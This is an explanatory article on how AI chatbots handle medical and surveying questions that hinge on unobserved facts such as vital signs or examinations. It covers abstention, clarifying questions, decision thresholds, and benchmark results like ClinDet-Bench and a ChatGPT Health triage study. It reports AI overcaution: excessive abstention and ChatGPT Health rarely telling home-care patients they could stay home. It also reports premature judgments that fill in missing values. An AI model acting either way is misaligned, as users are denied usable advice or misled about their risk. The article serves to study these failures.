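# Do AI models recognise what they cannot observe? Questions that depend on examination, measurement or inspection

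## What is a question that depends on something the model cannot observe?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce fitting replies. Such a model learns about a particular case only from what the user types or uploads. That is enough for many questions, but others depend on a fact that somebody would have to look, touch, measure or ask a third person to find out. Such a fact is *unobserved information* when nobody has passed it on and the model cannot perceive it. Most research on how models handle unobserved information comes from medicine, and some comes from robotics and engineering.

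A user writes, "My stomach has hurt since this morning. Can it wait until tomorrow?" It probably can. Yew, George and Allred (2023) write in *Acute Abdominal Pain in Adults*, a guide for family doctors, that about 10% of primary care patients with abdominal pain need immediate treatment, and they expect the share to be higher when the pain is recent. The share may well be different among people who ask a chatbot. It is hard to tell which patients need immediate treatment. One large study cited in the guide found more than 150 causes among emergency patients with recent abdominal pain.

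A clinician would learn something just by looking. A patient who lies very still may have peritonitis, an inflammation of the lining of the abdomen, while one who writhes may have a gallstone or a kidney stone. The clinician would then check temperature, pulse and blood pressure, because fever, a fast pulse and low blood pressure identify the patients at highest risk. Next, the clinician would press on the belly. If it tenses by itself under pressure, or hurts when the hand lets go, that again suggests peritonitis. Yew and colleagues also recommend a pregnancy test for every premenopausal woman with acute abdominal pain, even if she uses reliable contraception. Vital signs, examination findings and laboratory values make up the *objective data* of a case, as opposed to what the patient reports. A phone call to a daughter or a flatmate may add *collateral history*, which is information about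 the patient from someone else, such as that he has been confused since noon or that he takes blood thinners he didn't think to mention.

A house buyer who describes a damp patch on a bedroom ceiling and asks whether the roof timbers are sound is asking about wood that nobody has looked at. Even a surveyor in the house may not be able to inspect it. RICS, the British surveyors' professional body, says that a surveyor doing a Level 3 home survey does not lift floorboards or fitted carpets, or open up the fabric of the building, without the owner's or occupier's consent. The report has a box headed "Limitations on the inspection" for parts the surveyor could not reach. For the simpler Level 2 survey, RICS tells surveyors to recommend further investigation where they cannot reach a conclusion with reasonable confidence.

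### Three reasons for not knowing

A model might be unable to say whether the stomach ache can wait for three different reasons, and they have different cures.

The model may lack medical knowledge. For example, it may never have learned that a bowel without blood supply can cause severe pain while the belly feels almost normal to the touch. More training or a textbook would help.

The answer to a question may be uncertain even when all the test results are available, and the best reply is then a probability. According to Yew and colleagues, no white cell count or level of C-reactive protein (a blood marker of inflammation) can reliably confirm or exclude appendicitis, and about one in ten emergency patients with recent abdominal pain is diagnosed with "nonspecific abdominal pain", meaning that no cause was identified.

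A question depends on something the model cannot observe when the message lacks a fact that is needed to answer it and that somebody could obtain. For example, a person with a thermometer could take the patient's temperature in a minute.

Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, argue that chatbots are unsafe at *triage*, the decision how urgently a patient needs care, much more because they lack facts about the patient than because they lack medical knowledge. They cite a randomised study by Bean and colleagues with 1,298 members of the public and three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Given complete written cases, the models identified the relevant condition 94.9% of the time. When members of the public described the problem to the same models in conversation, the figure fell below 34.5%. Missing facts can explain only part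 of that drop, because the models often mentioned the right condition during the conversation but the final decision did not include it. The models are also old, but their medical knowledge was the same in both parts of the comparison, so a lack of it cannot explain the gap.

Missing facts are also easy to confuse with unclear wording. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline to answer when the information they are given is defective, treats missing information as a separate category from ambiguity, contradiction and false premises. "Stomach" is ambiguous because many people use the word for the whole belly, and the user can clarify what they meant. The user's temperature, however, has to be measured with a thermometer. Some facts fall in between, such as whether the user has vomited blood, which they know but have not typed. The model can observe none of these. The difference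 matters for what to do next, because the user can answer a question about vomiting, but someone has to press on the belly to find out whether it is rigid.

### What can reach an assistant today

Chatbots have accepted more than typed text for some time. OpenAI launched a health feature in ChatGPT in January 2026 with file uploads, photo analysis and voice (MacDailyNews, *OpenAI launches ‘ChatGPT Health’ featuring Apple Health integration*, 2026). Since the wider release in July, US users can connect records from hospital systems and Apple Health, the iPhone's store of health data, which also brings in readings from many wearables (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). The feature reached Android phones in November (Schwartz, *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android*, 2026). That same month, Apple started a study of its own health chatbot, which participants can let use their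 resting heart rate, activity, sleep and blood test results (ABC News, *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study*, 2026).

This could really help the user with the stomach ache. A watch might supply the pulse, and an old hospital record might show that a surgeon took out the appendix years ago. But OpenAI warns that connected information may be incomplete or out of date, for example when a medicine stays on the list after the patient has stopped taking it. A record made last year also can't show the state of the user's belly this morning.

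A camera provides some of the missing information, and doctors who see patients by video have found out roughly how much. *Telehealth and chronic pain management from rapid adaptation to long-term implementation* rates looking as by far the easiest part of an examination to do remotely and lists listening and tapping among the harder ones. *Physical Examinations via Video for Patients With Heart Failure* mentions guiding a relative through using a blood pressure monitor as a workaround. No technology yet allows palpation (feeling the body with the hands) at a distance, according to *Challenges of Telemedicine during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a systematic review.

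The user could press on their own belly and type in the result. In *Standardized Exam of the Abdomen Protocol Through Telemedicine in the Emergency Department*, Abdul-Nabi, Arabi and colleagues (2026) tested a similar self-examination with 103 patients in Beirut. Each patient watched a two-minute video, pressed on seven regions of the abdomen and reported where it hurt. A junior doctor and then a senior one examined the same patient without knowing what the patient had found. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two examiners agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. In the right lower part of the abdomen, where appendicitis usually hurts, kappa was 0.47 between patients and the junior doctor and 0.36 between patients and the senior one. In the right upper part it was 0.13. Yet more than nine in ten patients who gave feedback felt confident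 doing the examination.

The doctors did not agree very well with each other either (0.55 in the right lower part), so some of the disagreement comes from the method rather than the patients. The study also left out people with severe pain or unstable vital signs, for whom a mistake would be most dangerous. Abdul-Nabi and colleagues suggest that patients lack the training to tell pain from signs such as guarding, and that it is hard to press deeply on one's own belly. That seems right, and it means that "it hurts when I press" is different evidence in a chat window than in a doctor's notes.

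Measurements that people report can also mislead. McCulloch, Morelli and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement between self-reported and researcher-measured height, weight and blood pressure measurements*, studied 365 people who had ordered the contraceptive pill online in London between 2017 and 2019. Reported and measured values agreed well for body mass index, calculated from height and weight (kappa 0.72), but hardly agreed for blood pressure (0.06). Of eleven people with a high measured blood pressure, only one had reported a high reading. Around 90% of those who described their method had measured in an acceptable way, so it would be unfair to blame carelessness. Blood pressure varies, and the two readings were typically 20 days apart, so a reported reading may have been accurate when it was taken and still differ from a later one.

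An examination narrows down the possibilities, sometimes a great deal, but does not always settle the diagnosis. Lyon and Clark (2006), in *Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain in Older Patients*, warn that an older patient's examination can look misleadingly benign even when an abdominal aneurysm has ruptured.

### Five replies to the same message

Here are five things a model could write back to the user with the stomach ache.

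- "It sounds like indigestion, but I don't know your temperature or whether your belly is hard to the touch, and either could change my answer." This is *flagging*: saying which needed information is missing, whether or not an answer comes with it.
- "I can't tell whether this can wait." This is *abstention*, declining to give a definite answer.
- "Have you vomited, and was there blood in it?" A *clarifying question* asks the user for a missing fact.
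- "If you have a fever, feel faint or can't bear anyone pressing on your belly, go to the emergency department now. If none of that is true and the pain stays mild, it can wait until tomorrow." A *conditional answer* states how it would change with the missing fact.
- "Please ring a nurse line now and let the nurse decide whether someone should examine you tonight." This is *deferral*, which passes the decision to a person or system that can obtain the missing information or decide better.

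One reply can do several of these at once. The conditional answer above also gives the user three things to check, whereas a bare "I can't tell" leaves them with no idea what to do next.

Researchers do not always keep these replies apart, so a published "abstention rate" may include many flags and clarifying questions. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test with unanswerable questions, uses an *LLM judge*, a second language model that grades the first one's answers. The judge is instructed to count both "I don't know" and pointing out problems in the question as abstention. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reuses much of that wording and counts requests for clarification and remarks about missing context as abstention, but it also has a judge assess separately whether the model detected the missing conditions.

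### Why "consult a doctor" is not a flag

Many health answers end with a line such as "I'm not a doctor, so please consult one if you are worried." This resembles both a flag and a deferral but is neither, because it doesn't tell the user which missing fact to check and doesn't hand over the decision. The user asked whether to go today or tomorrow, and the line leaves that open. It would fit equally well under an answer about vitamin tablets or an ingrown toenail, so it gives the user no information about the stomach ache.

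*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses this distinction to label sentences in a model's written-out reasoning that note a gap. Its classifier accepts a sentence only if it states that a particular input, or the evidence for an answer, is missing or unknown. General uncertainty, hedging and plans to check for missing information do not count. The *AbstentionBench* instructions are looser. They exclude direct answers that lack sufficient caveats from the label "abstention", so a stock disclaimer might be enough for some answers to qualify.

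Surveyors have a professional rule about the same temptation, which Grayson and Carle quote from the RICS Home Survey Standard, in force since March 2021. If a visible defect makes a surveyor suspect damage in a concealed part of the building, the surveyor must recommend further investigation, but must not do so "just because a given building element is inaccessible". The standard's example is a roof slope that nobody can see from the ground, above a roof void with no sign of a defect. Without such a rule, surveyors could protect themselves by recommending investigation of everything, which would not tell the buyer where the risk lies.

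This applies only partly to chatbots. The surveyor has been inside the roof void, and its condition is evidence about the slope he cannot see, but the model has inspected nothing. If the user does not mention a fever, there may be no fever, or nobody may have taken a temperature. Sivanathan and colleagues use the phrase "reasoning from silence" for the skill of recognising that a patient may have left something out because nobody asked. A model therefore has reason to flag missing information more often than a surveyor does, but it still has to be selective. It should mention the missing temperature, which could change the advice, but not last year's cholesterol.

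### Two opposite errors

A question is *determinable* if its answer is the same for every possible value of the missing facts, and a model can reasonably give a definite answer to it. A definite answer to an undeterminable question is a *premature judgment*. The opposite error, *excessive abstention*, is declining to answer a question that the available information settles.

Premature judgment does the most harm when it leads to *under-triage*, which means treating a case as less urgent than it is. Sivanathan and colleagues give the example of a 41-year-old woman who tells a triage tool that she has had a headache since yesterday. She does not mention that it peaked within seconds as she lifted a suitcase, or that it was the worst of her life, and the tool does not ask. It suggests tension headache or migraine and sends her to routine follow-up. Every sentence of that reply might be reasonable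 given her message, but the details she left out point to bleeding around the brain.

CBINEWS's *OpenAI推出ChatGPT健康功能，次日即被诉要求下架* (2026) reports a similar case, a lawsuit that Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, filed in July 2026. He alleges that GPT-4o played down his dizziness and the large swings in his blood pressure and advised him to stay in his recliner. He says he put off treatment for about six weeks before a massive pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) nearly killed him in July 2025. OpenAI denies the allegations, which have not been proven.

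Premature judgment can be alarming as well as reassuring. If a user reports only a stomach ache since morning, "Go to the emergency department at once" is also a definite answer without the facts to support it. The risk here is *over-triage*, or too much urgency. Sivanathan and colleagues list crowded emergency departments, chains of further tests and alarm fatigue among its harms, and they would not give credit to a system that handles uncertainty by referring everyone.

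Excessive abstention can look like caution. Suppose the user had instead written that the pain was excruciating and had lasted two hours, and that he had vomited something like coffee grounds. TriageLogic's *Adult Abdominal Pain* (2026), a telephone triage protocol for men, sends a caller to the emergency department for either severe pain lasting more than an hour or vomit containing red blood or black material. Neither criterion requires a physical examination. A model that answered "I can't assess this without a physical examination" would be right about its limits, but it would leave a man who may be bleeding internally to decide for himself whether to wait until morning.

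## When would the missing observation change the answer?

A question is determinable if its answer stays the same for every value the missing facts could have. Checking this takes a lot of work for a stomach ache, which has many possible causes, but is easy for the point scores that doctors use to sort patients by risk. Researchers have therefore used such scores to test whether models can tell which questions are determinable.

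### A rule for point scores

A patient collects points on a clinical score for findings such as a fast pulse, and the score's users do something once the total reaches a threshold, T. If some findings are missing, one can still work out two totals. S_min is the total if every missing finding adds as few points as it can, and S_max is the total if every missing finding adds as many as it can. Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *ClinDet-Bench*, a test of eight language models, use these totals to sort cases:

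- If S_min ≥ T, the patient meets the criterion whatever the missing findings are.
- If S_max < T, the patient does not meet it, whatever the missing findings are.
- If S_min < T ≤ S_max, the case is open, because the missing findings decide it.

The CURB-65 score for pneumonia is a good example. According to NICE's *Pneumonia* (2025), the current guideline for the health service in England, a patient gets one point each for confusion, blood urea above 7 mmol per litre, 30 or more breaths per minute, low blood pressure, and being 65 or older. A total of 0 or 1 means a low risk of death (under 3%), 2 an intermediate risk, and 3 to 5 a high risk (over 15%).

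Suppose a 70-year-old man whose doctor has diagnosed pneumonia rings a helpline to ask how serious it is. He knows the date and where he is, so he gets no point for confusion. Nobody has counted his breaths, measured his blood pressure or tested his urea. His age gives him one point and the three missing findings could add three more, so S_min = 1 and S_max = 4. His risk is more than low if he scores at least T = 2. This threshold lies between the two totals, so the case is open.

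Now his daughter takes the phone and says that since this morning he hasn't known what day it is or whose house he is in. New disorientation adds a point, which makes S_min = 2 and S_max = 5. This collateral history is enough to establish, without another measurement, that his risk is more than low whatever the other three findings are.

The answer is settled only for that question, though. If the helpline wants to know whether he is at high risk, T is 3, and his possible totals, from 2 to 5, fall on both sides of it. Whether the missing facts prevent an answer therefore depends on the question, even for the same patient. In this case the helpline doesn't need to know whether he is at high risk. NICE has a shorter score for use outside hospital, CRB65, which leaves out urea. It advises doctors to consider sending patients with 2 or more points to hospital, and the confused 70-year-old already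 has 2.

The rule can also show that a patient's risk is low when a measurement is missing. A clear-headed 50-year-old with normal breathing and blood pressure scores at most 1 on CURB-65, which is low risk, whatever her urea is. A model that refused to call her risk low because the blood test was missing would be abstaining excessively.

When a case is undecided, the same arithmetic can be used to identify which missing facts are worth asking for. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, treats a missing fact as relevant if it could change the risk category for at least one combination of the other missing facts. One of his examples uses the HEART score for chest pain, on which 0 to 3 points mean low risk. The blood test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, can add up to 2 points. If a patient has 2 points and only troponin is missing, the total could be from 2 to 4, so the troponin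 is worth checking. If the patient has 0 points, the total cannot exceed 2, so the result would not change the category.

### The right action can be clear when the diagnosis is not

People who write to a chatbot about a stomach ache mostly want to know what to do, and it can be possible to tell them that without knowing the diagnosis. The man in the previous section who vomited something like coffee grounds might have a stomach ulcer or one of several other sources of bleeding. Nobody can tell which from a chat, but he should go to the emergency department in any case. Conversely, the 70-year-old on the phone had a diagnosis from the start, but it was still unclear where to treat him.

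Often the possible causes do not all call for the same action, and then the choice depends on how likely the dangerous ones are and how bad each mistake would be. Let p be the probability that the user with the stomach ache has an emergency. Suppose that staying at home with an emergency does 50 units of harm and that a needless trip to the emergency department does 1. (These numbers are invented, and only their ratio matters.) Staying at home then costs 50 × p on average. Going costs 1 × (1 − p) on average, since the trip is needless only if there is no emergency. Going is better when

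50p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/51, or about 2%.

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the general formula as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Here B is 50 and H is 1.

A user with a 3% chance of an emergency should go, even though the trip will probably turn out to be needless. A model can recommend the trip firmly without claiming to know what is wrong.

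The result depends heavily on how much worse a missed emergency is than a needless visit. Yew and colleagues report that 10% of primary care patients with abdominal pain need immediate treatment. If the same were true of chatbot users, and a missed emergency were 50 times as bad as a needless visit, everyone with a stomach ache would be better off going to the emergency department, unless something in their message made an emergency much less likely. Anybody who finds this absurd has to argue that 10% is too high for chatbot users or that 50 is too high a ratio. At 10%, going is the better choice whenever a missed emergency is more than nine times as bad as a needless visit, and many people would say that it is.

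A needless visit also harms some people more than others. For a single parent with a sleeping toddler and no insurance, it might do 5 units of harm instead of 1, which raises the threshold to 5/55, or about 9%. Djulbegovic and colleagues account for this by adding to the formula the weight that a patient gives to the harms of treatment relative to those of the disease. A chatbot usually doesn't know that weight either, so the user's circumstances can also be missing information that changes the answer.

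Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against double counting. The formula assumes that the probability of disease and the harm it does are independent, which fails when doctors define the disease by the outcome that treatment should prevent. The same mistake is easy to make with a stomach ache. If "emergency" means "anything that would end badly at home", the bad outcome counts towards both the probability and the 50 units.

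### When is a missing fact worth getting?

So far the user could only go or stay, but in reality they could first take their temperature or have somebody examine them. The *value of information* is how much learning a fact before acting reduces the expected loss. It is zero if no possible result would change the action.

Suppose p = 10% and the losses are again 50 for a missed emergency and 1 for a needless visit. Without further information the user should go, with an average loss of 0.9. But suppose a nurse next door can examine them immediately for free. She recognises 95% of emergencies and correctly reassures 80% of people who have none. If she finds nothing worrying, the probability of an emergency drops to about 0.7%, below the 2% threshold, so the user can stay at home. With her examination, the average loss is 0.43, of which 0.25 comes from missed emergencies and 0.18 from needless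 visits. The examination therefore reduces the average loss by 0.47, about half the loss from one needless visit.

Suppose instead that the user presses on their own belly, and that this gives the right result for only 80% of people with an emergency and 80% of people without one. After a reassuring result, the probability of an emergency is still 2.7%. The user should go whatever the result, so the self-examination has no value for this decision. It may even do harm if the result reassures them more than it should. The confidence shown by patients in the Beirut study suggests that this is a real risk.

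Pauker and Kassirer turned this reasoning into a rule for doctors in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They used the test's accuracy and risks and the treatment's benefits and risks to derive two thresholds for the patient's probability of disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability is below the lower "testing threshold", and should treat without testing if it is above the upper "test-treatment threshold". The test is worth doing only between the two. For the nurse next door, the thresholds are about 0.4% and 24%. The range would be narrower if she charged money or took an hour to arrive.

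A chatbot therefore should not ask for every fact it lacks. Above the upper threshold, asking for the user's temperature only delays the trip to get care. Between the two thresholds, the temperature could change the advice, and if nobody can measure it at home, the model can refer the user to someone who can.

New information can also make a model more likely to answer without making its answers more accurate. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) showed models 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the evidence about each of 50 synthetic patients. A model could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or pass the case to a clinician. In 105 situations where Qwen 3.8 27B asked for a fact with evidence still hidden, Yang and Wu compared the effect of revealing that fact with the effect of revealing a random one. The model gave a diagnosis in 68% of cases after the fact it requested and 57% after the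 random fact, and a correct diagnosis in 44% and 38% of cases, respectively. Both differences could be due to chance. About two thirds of the diagnoses it gave were correct in either condition.

### How well do models tell the two kinds of case apart?

*ClinDet-Bench* is the most direct test of this. Watanabe and colleagues chose 16 widely used clinical scores, including CURB-65, the Apgar score for newborn babies and the Alvarado score for appendicitis. One of their examples is a man of 65 with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. On the CHADS2 score, 2 points mean a high risk of stroke, and an earlier stroke is worth 2 points by itself. If the description mentions an earlier stroke, that is enough to classify him as high risk. If it leaves out the stroke and the rest of his medical history, there isn't enough information to tell whether he is at high risk.

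A physician with ten years of experience wrote and checked the cases. The final version, from July 2026, has 188 cases: 64 with complete information, 60 that can be determined despite missing information, and 64 that cannot be determined. The model has to choose between "Met", "Not met" and "Unable to determine".

A model could fail because it does not know a score. To rule this out, Watanabe and colleagues first asked each model to explain all 16 scores, then tested it only on those it had explained correctly. OpenAI's o3-pro explained all 16 correctly, and Llama 4 Maverick explained 11. Adding back the excluded scores changed no model's overall accuracy by more than two percentage points.

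The researchers used three prompts. The basic prompt asks only for the judgment, and the step-by-step prompt tells the model to reason first. The cautious prompt adds a plea to select "Unable to determine" when unsure, with the claim that the person asking will otherwise go to prison. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Complete, step by step | Determinable, step by step | Undeterminable, basic | Undeterminable, step by step | Undeterminable, cautious |
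|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96 | 85 | 9 | 38 | 30 |
| o3-pro | 100 | 98 | 39 | 38 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 77 | 58 | 65 | 58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 97 | 53 | 53 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98 | 96 | 60 | 63 | 68 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98 | 74 | 64 | 68 | 75 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98 | 89 | 41 | 36 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 80 | 52 | 62 | 65 |

The models made almost no mistakes when they had complete information. When the answer could not be determined, they often gave a definite one anyway. With the basic prompt, GPT-5.2 was right in only 9% of these undeterminable cases, far below the 33% expected from picking one of the three options at random. Abstaining too often was less common, but with the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 each got at least a fifth of the determinable cases wrong.

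In an earlier version from February 2026, Watanabe and colleagues used 94 cases. GPT-5.2 scored 11% on the undeterminable cases with the basic prompt and 57% with step-by-step reasoning. When the team doubled the number of cases, the first score barely changed, but the second fell to 38%. GPT-5.2 answered only 28 undeterminable cases in the earlier version and 56 in the later one, so differences of about ten points between models in the table may be due to chance. The large gap between complete and undeterminable cases is much more reliable, because all eight models show it in both versions.

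### Filling in the blanks

The physician also read the models' step-by-step reasoning to see where it went wrong. In the final version, 186 of 245 errors (76%) came from the models assuming plausible values for the missing findings and answering as if those values were known. In the February version, the figure was 102 of 125 (82%).

Gemini 3 Pro assessed whether a 46-year-old man with acute pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas, met the criterion for severe disease, which was a score of at least 3 points. He had 0 points from the available findings, but four blood values were missing, so his total could be anything from 0 to 4. The model listed the missing values and correctly noted that at least three would have to be abnormal for him to meet the criterion. It still concluded that he did not meet it, because the available findings were below the cut-offs.

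This argument has some merit, because three abnormal values out of four may well be unlikely, and a doctor who had to act at once would take that into account. But the question was whether the patient met the criterion, the model could have chosen "Unable to determine", and a hospital can measure all four values. The best reply would have been something like "probably not severe, but check calcium, urea, albumin and LDH", which *ClinDet-Bench* does not offer as an option. Some answers the benchmark counts as premature judgment may therefore be reasonable estimates that the model had to express as one of three options.

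Another 41 errors came from assuming that a missing observation must affect the answer, and either abstaining or picking the more severe category to be safe. GPT-5.2 added up 7 Apgar points for a newborn whose muscle tone score was missing. A total of 7 or more counts as normal and muscle tone can only add points, so the baby's score was normal in any case. The model correctly replied that it could not determine the total, but wrongly concluded that it could not say whether the baby was in the normal range.

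Models and prompts that did better on undeterminable cases tended to do worse on determinable ones. The rank correlation was −0.45 in the February version (p = 0.027) but only −0.35 in the final one (p = 0.097), which is no longer significant by the usual standard. Watanabe and colleagues overstate this result when they write that fewer premature conclusions inevitably mean more unnecessary abstention. When they replaced the basic prompt with the cautious one, Llama 4 Maverick improved on undeterminable cases but fell from 83% to 74% on determinable ones. Claude Opus 4.5, however, improved from 60% to 68% on undeterminable cases and stayed at 95% on determinable ones.

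An extra experiment by Watanabe and colleagues is even stronger evidence against a fixed trade-off. They put the S_min and S_max rule in the prompt, with three worked examples from a score that was not in the test. All eight models then got 88% to 98% of the undeterminable cases right and 89% to 98% of the determinable ones. GPT-5.2 reached 96% and 94%. The models could evidently do the check but mostly failed to start it on their own. Asking them to grade their own answers afterwards did not help.

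Patients would not know how to write the improved prompt, so Watanabe and colleagues see little practical use in it. But the company that runs a medical chatbot could write it for them. A harder problem is that the prompt needs a score with known points and a known threshold, and most questions don't come with one.

### A newer model and real case reports

Vera Zúñiga's study from September 2026 used a more recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, and let it ask questions. He generated 1,200 synthetic emergency cases for six calculators, including CURB-65 and HEART, and designed half of them so that the notes left the risk category open. The model could question a simulated clinician, run the calculator, answer, or declare the case undeterminable. It found the right category in 99.6% of cases and answered too early in 0.2%. When the simulated clinician sometimes gave wrong answers or did not know,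 the model answered too early in 2.7%.

This is far better than the results in *ClinDet-Bench*. The newer model may be one reason, but Claude Opus 5.5 also had a list of the inputs, a calculator and somebody to ask. With the rule in its prompt, the older Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached 98% on undeterminable cases. Both results suggest that a good model with the right set-up can handle missing information in a point score. They don't show what Claude Opus 5.5 would do if a user simply typed in half of a case.

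Vera Zúñiga also tested a system in which a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, only read the notes and marked each finding as present, absent or unknown. Ordinary computer code then worked out the possible scores and asked only questions that could change the category. This system was right in 99.4% of cases and asked an average of 0.92 questions per case. Asking about every missing finding gave the same accuracy but required an average of 1.78. About one in ten of the questions Claude Opus 5.5 asked could not have changed the category.

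When the code treated missing findings as normal, accuracy fell to 91.2% and 8.5% of patients were placed in too low a risk category. The share would differ in a real emergency department, because many open cases had been included deliberately. But the shortcut is common. MedCalc-Bench, the standard test of how well models calculate medical scores, counts a finding that the note does not mention as absent or normal. A model that fills in normal values therefore does well on that test, but it does badly on *ClinDet-Bench*.

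Vera Zúñiga applied his code to 584 published reports of real patients, and only 52% contained enough information to determine the risk category. The share was 90% for PERC, a rule for excluding blood clots in the lungs, and 13% for HEART. Case reports are not meant for calculating HEART scores, so notes from a chest pain clinic may be more complete. Messages from patients are probably less complete, since few people at home know their troponin level.

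### Cases without a sharp threshold

Real cases seldom come with a known correct answer. Even where there is a score, NICE tells doctors to use it together with clinical judgement, because other illnesses or pregnancy can change what it means for the patient. It also advises sending anyone with signs of a more serious illness to hospital, whatever their score. The decision about where to treat a patient may therefore still be open even when the case is settled on CURB-65.

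Without a way to score the choice of action, it is hard to tell which cases have enough evidence for a diagnosis. Yang and Wu gave identical evidence to GPT 5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B, and in 137 of 200 situations at least two of the three chose different actions. Even when given all the evidence, they disagreed in 37 of 50 cases, mostly because Qwen asked for more information when the others gave a diagnosis. Some of the disagreement may come from the settings, since Yang and Wu had switched off step-by-step reasoning for GPT but not for the other two. They could mark a diagnosis as right or wrong, but not a decision to ask or defer, because their data did not include the best action for each situation.

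Taken literally, the rule from *ClinDet-Bench* would make almost every medical question undeterminable. Nearly any message about a stomach ache is compatible with some rare disease, and so are many normal examinations. A usable standard has to leave out possibilities that are too unlikely to affect what the person should do, and that threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If missing an emergency is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, a 1% chance of an emergency is small enough to stay at home and a 3% chance is not. Few doctors could tell 1% from 3% from a short message, so careful people will disagree about many of these cases. A benchmark that allows only one correct answer for each would sometimes mark a sensible reply as wrong.

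## How do answers change when vital signs and examination findings are left out?

Doctors can often diagnose a patient before examining them. In *Relative contributions of history-taking, physical examination, and laboratory investigation to diagnosis and management of medical outpatients* (1975), Hampton, Harrison and colleagues asked physicians to write down a diagnosis after each step of a first appointment. For 66 of 80 patients, the diagnosis they made after reading the referral letter and taking the history agreed with the one they finally accepted. The examination was useful in seven cases and laboratory tests in another seven. In *Contributions of the History, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation in Making Medical Diagnoses* (1992), Peterson, Holbrook and colleagues found that the history led to the final diagnosis in 61 of 80 outpatients, the examination in 10 and laboratory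 tests in 9.

A chatbot may lose more by not examining patients than these studies suggest. The physicians who took the histories chose the questions and could see the patient's colour and breathing throughout. Hampton's physicians had also read a letter from another doctor, who may already have examined the patient. The patients were outpatients with appointments, who are rarely emergencies. In Peterson's study, the examination and tests produced few new diagnoses, but they raised the physicians' confidence in the correct one from 7.1 to 9.3 on a ten-point scale, partly by excluding alternatives. Someone deciding whether a stomach ache can wait until morning mainly needs to exclude the dangerous causes.

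Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes a test of 21 models, including Gemini 1.5 Flash, Grok 4 and GPT-5, on 29 published cases. The researchers first gave the models the patient's age, sex and symptoms, then added examination findings and laboratory results. With all the information, every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. But they all failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the patient's problem.

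The missing data probably explain only part of that gap. A good list of possible diagnoses is harder to produce than a single diagnosis, even for the same patient, and some of the published cases may have been in the models' training data. A cleaner test would be to ask the models the same question about the same patient twice, once with the objective data and once without.

### The same patients with and without measurements

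Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues did this in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health feature, from 9 to 11 January 2026, starting two days after its launch. Their study log lists the underlying model as gpt-5-mini with thinking. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls the study the first independent safety evaluation of the product.

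The team wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One version contained only symptoms and medical history, and the other added objective data. The researchers also varied four factors: the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's gender (man or woman), whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether something made care hard to reach. Each factor has two settings, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations and 30 × 2 × 16 = 960 answers. In this *factorial design*, every setting of one factor appears equally often with every setting of the others, so the researchers can estimate each factor's effect separately.

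As one of the journal's reviewers pointed out, most of the variations hardly changed the advice, so the 960 answers contain less information than 960 independent answers would. The number of scenarios therefore matters more than the number of answers.

ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had used clinical guidelines to set the correct level for each scenario. For half of the scenarios, they accepted two neighbouring levels. The table covers the other half, which have only one correct level each.

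| Correct advice | Scenarios | Correct with objective data | Correct without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 4 | 65.6% | 4.7% |
| Doctor in the next few weeks | 4 | 96.9% | 89.1% |
| Doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 5 | 86.2% | 67.5% |
| Emergency department now | 2 | 43.8% | 53.1% |
| All | 15 | 77.9% | 54.6% |

The biggest difference is for patients who could safely stay at home. Without vital signs and examination findings, ChatGPT Health told these patients they could stay at home in only 3 of 64 answers. The excess caution was fairly mild. According to Healthcare Brew (2026), it told such patients to do things like book a doctor's appointment and sent none of them to the emergency department.

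Even with the data, 22 of ChatGPT Health's 64 answers in the four home-care scenarios were too cautious. At least 15 of those 22 were about one scenario, a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding. ChatGPT Health was too cautious in 31 of 32 answers to that scenario, counting the versions with and without the data. In the other three scenarios, at most 7 of 48 answers were too cautious when the data were included.

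The advice given without the data may not have been wrong. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the same correct answer for both versions of a scenario. One of the home-care patients has palpitations from harmless extra heartbeats. A doctor would usually want a heart tracing before calling them harmless, and without one, an appointment in the next few weeks seems sensible. The question may therefore be answerable only with the data. If so, some of the 61-point drop could reflect reasonable caution about missing facts, which the scoring counts as error. It could also reflect a habit of sending everybody to a doctor, because both would lead to the same answer choice.

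### When normal results reassure too much

For emergencies, the difference was in the opposite direction, but it was based on two scenarios and was far from statistically significant (p = 0.62). The results for each scenario are more informative than the average.

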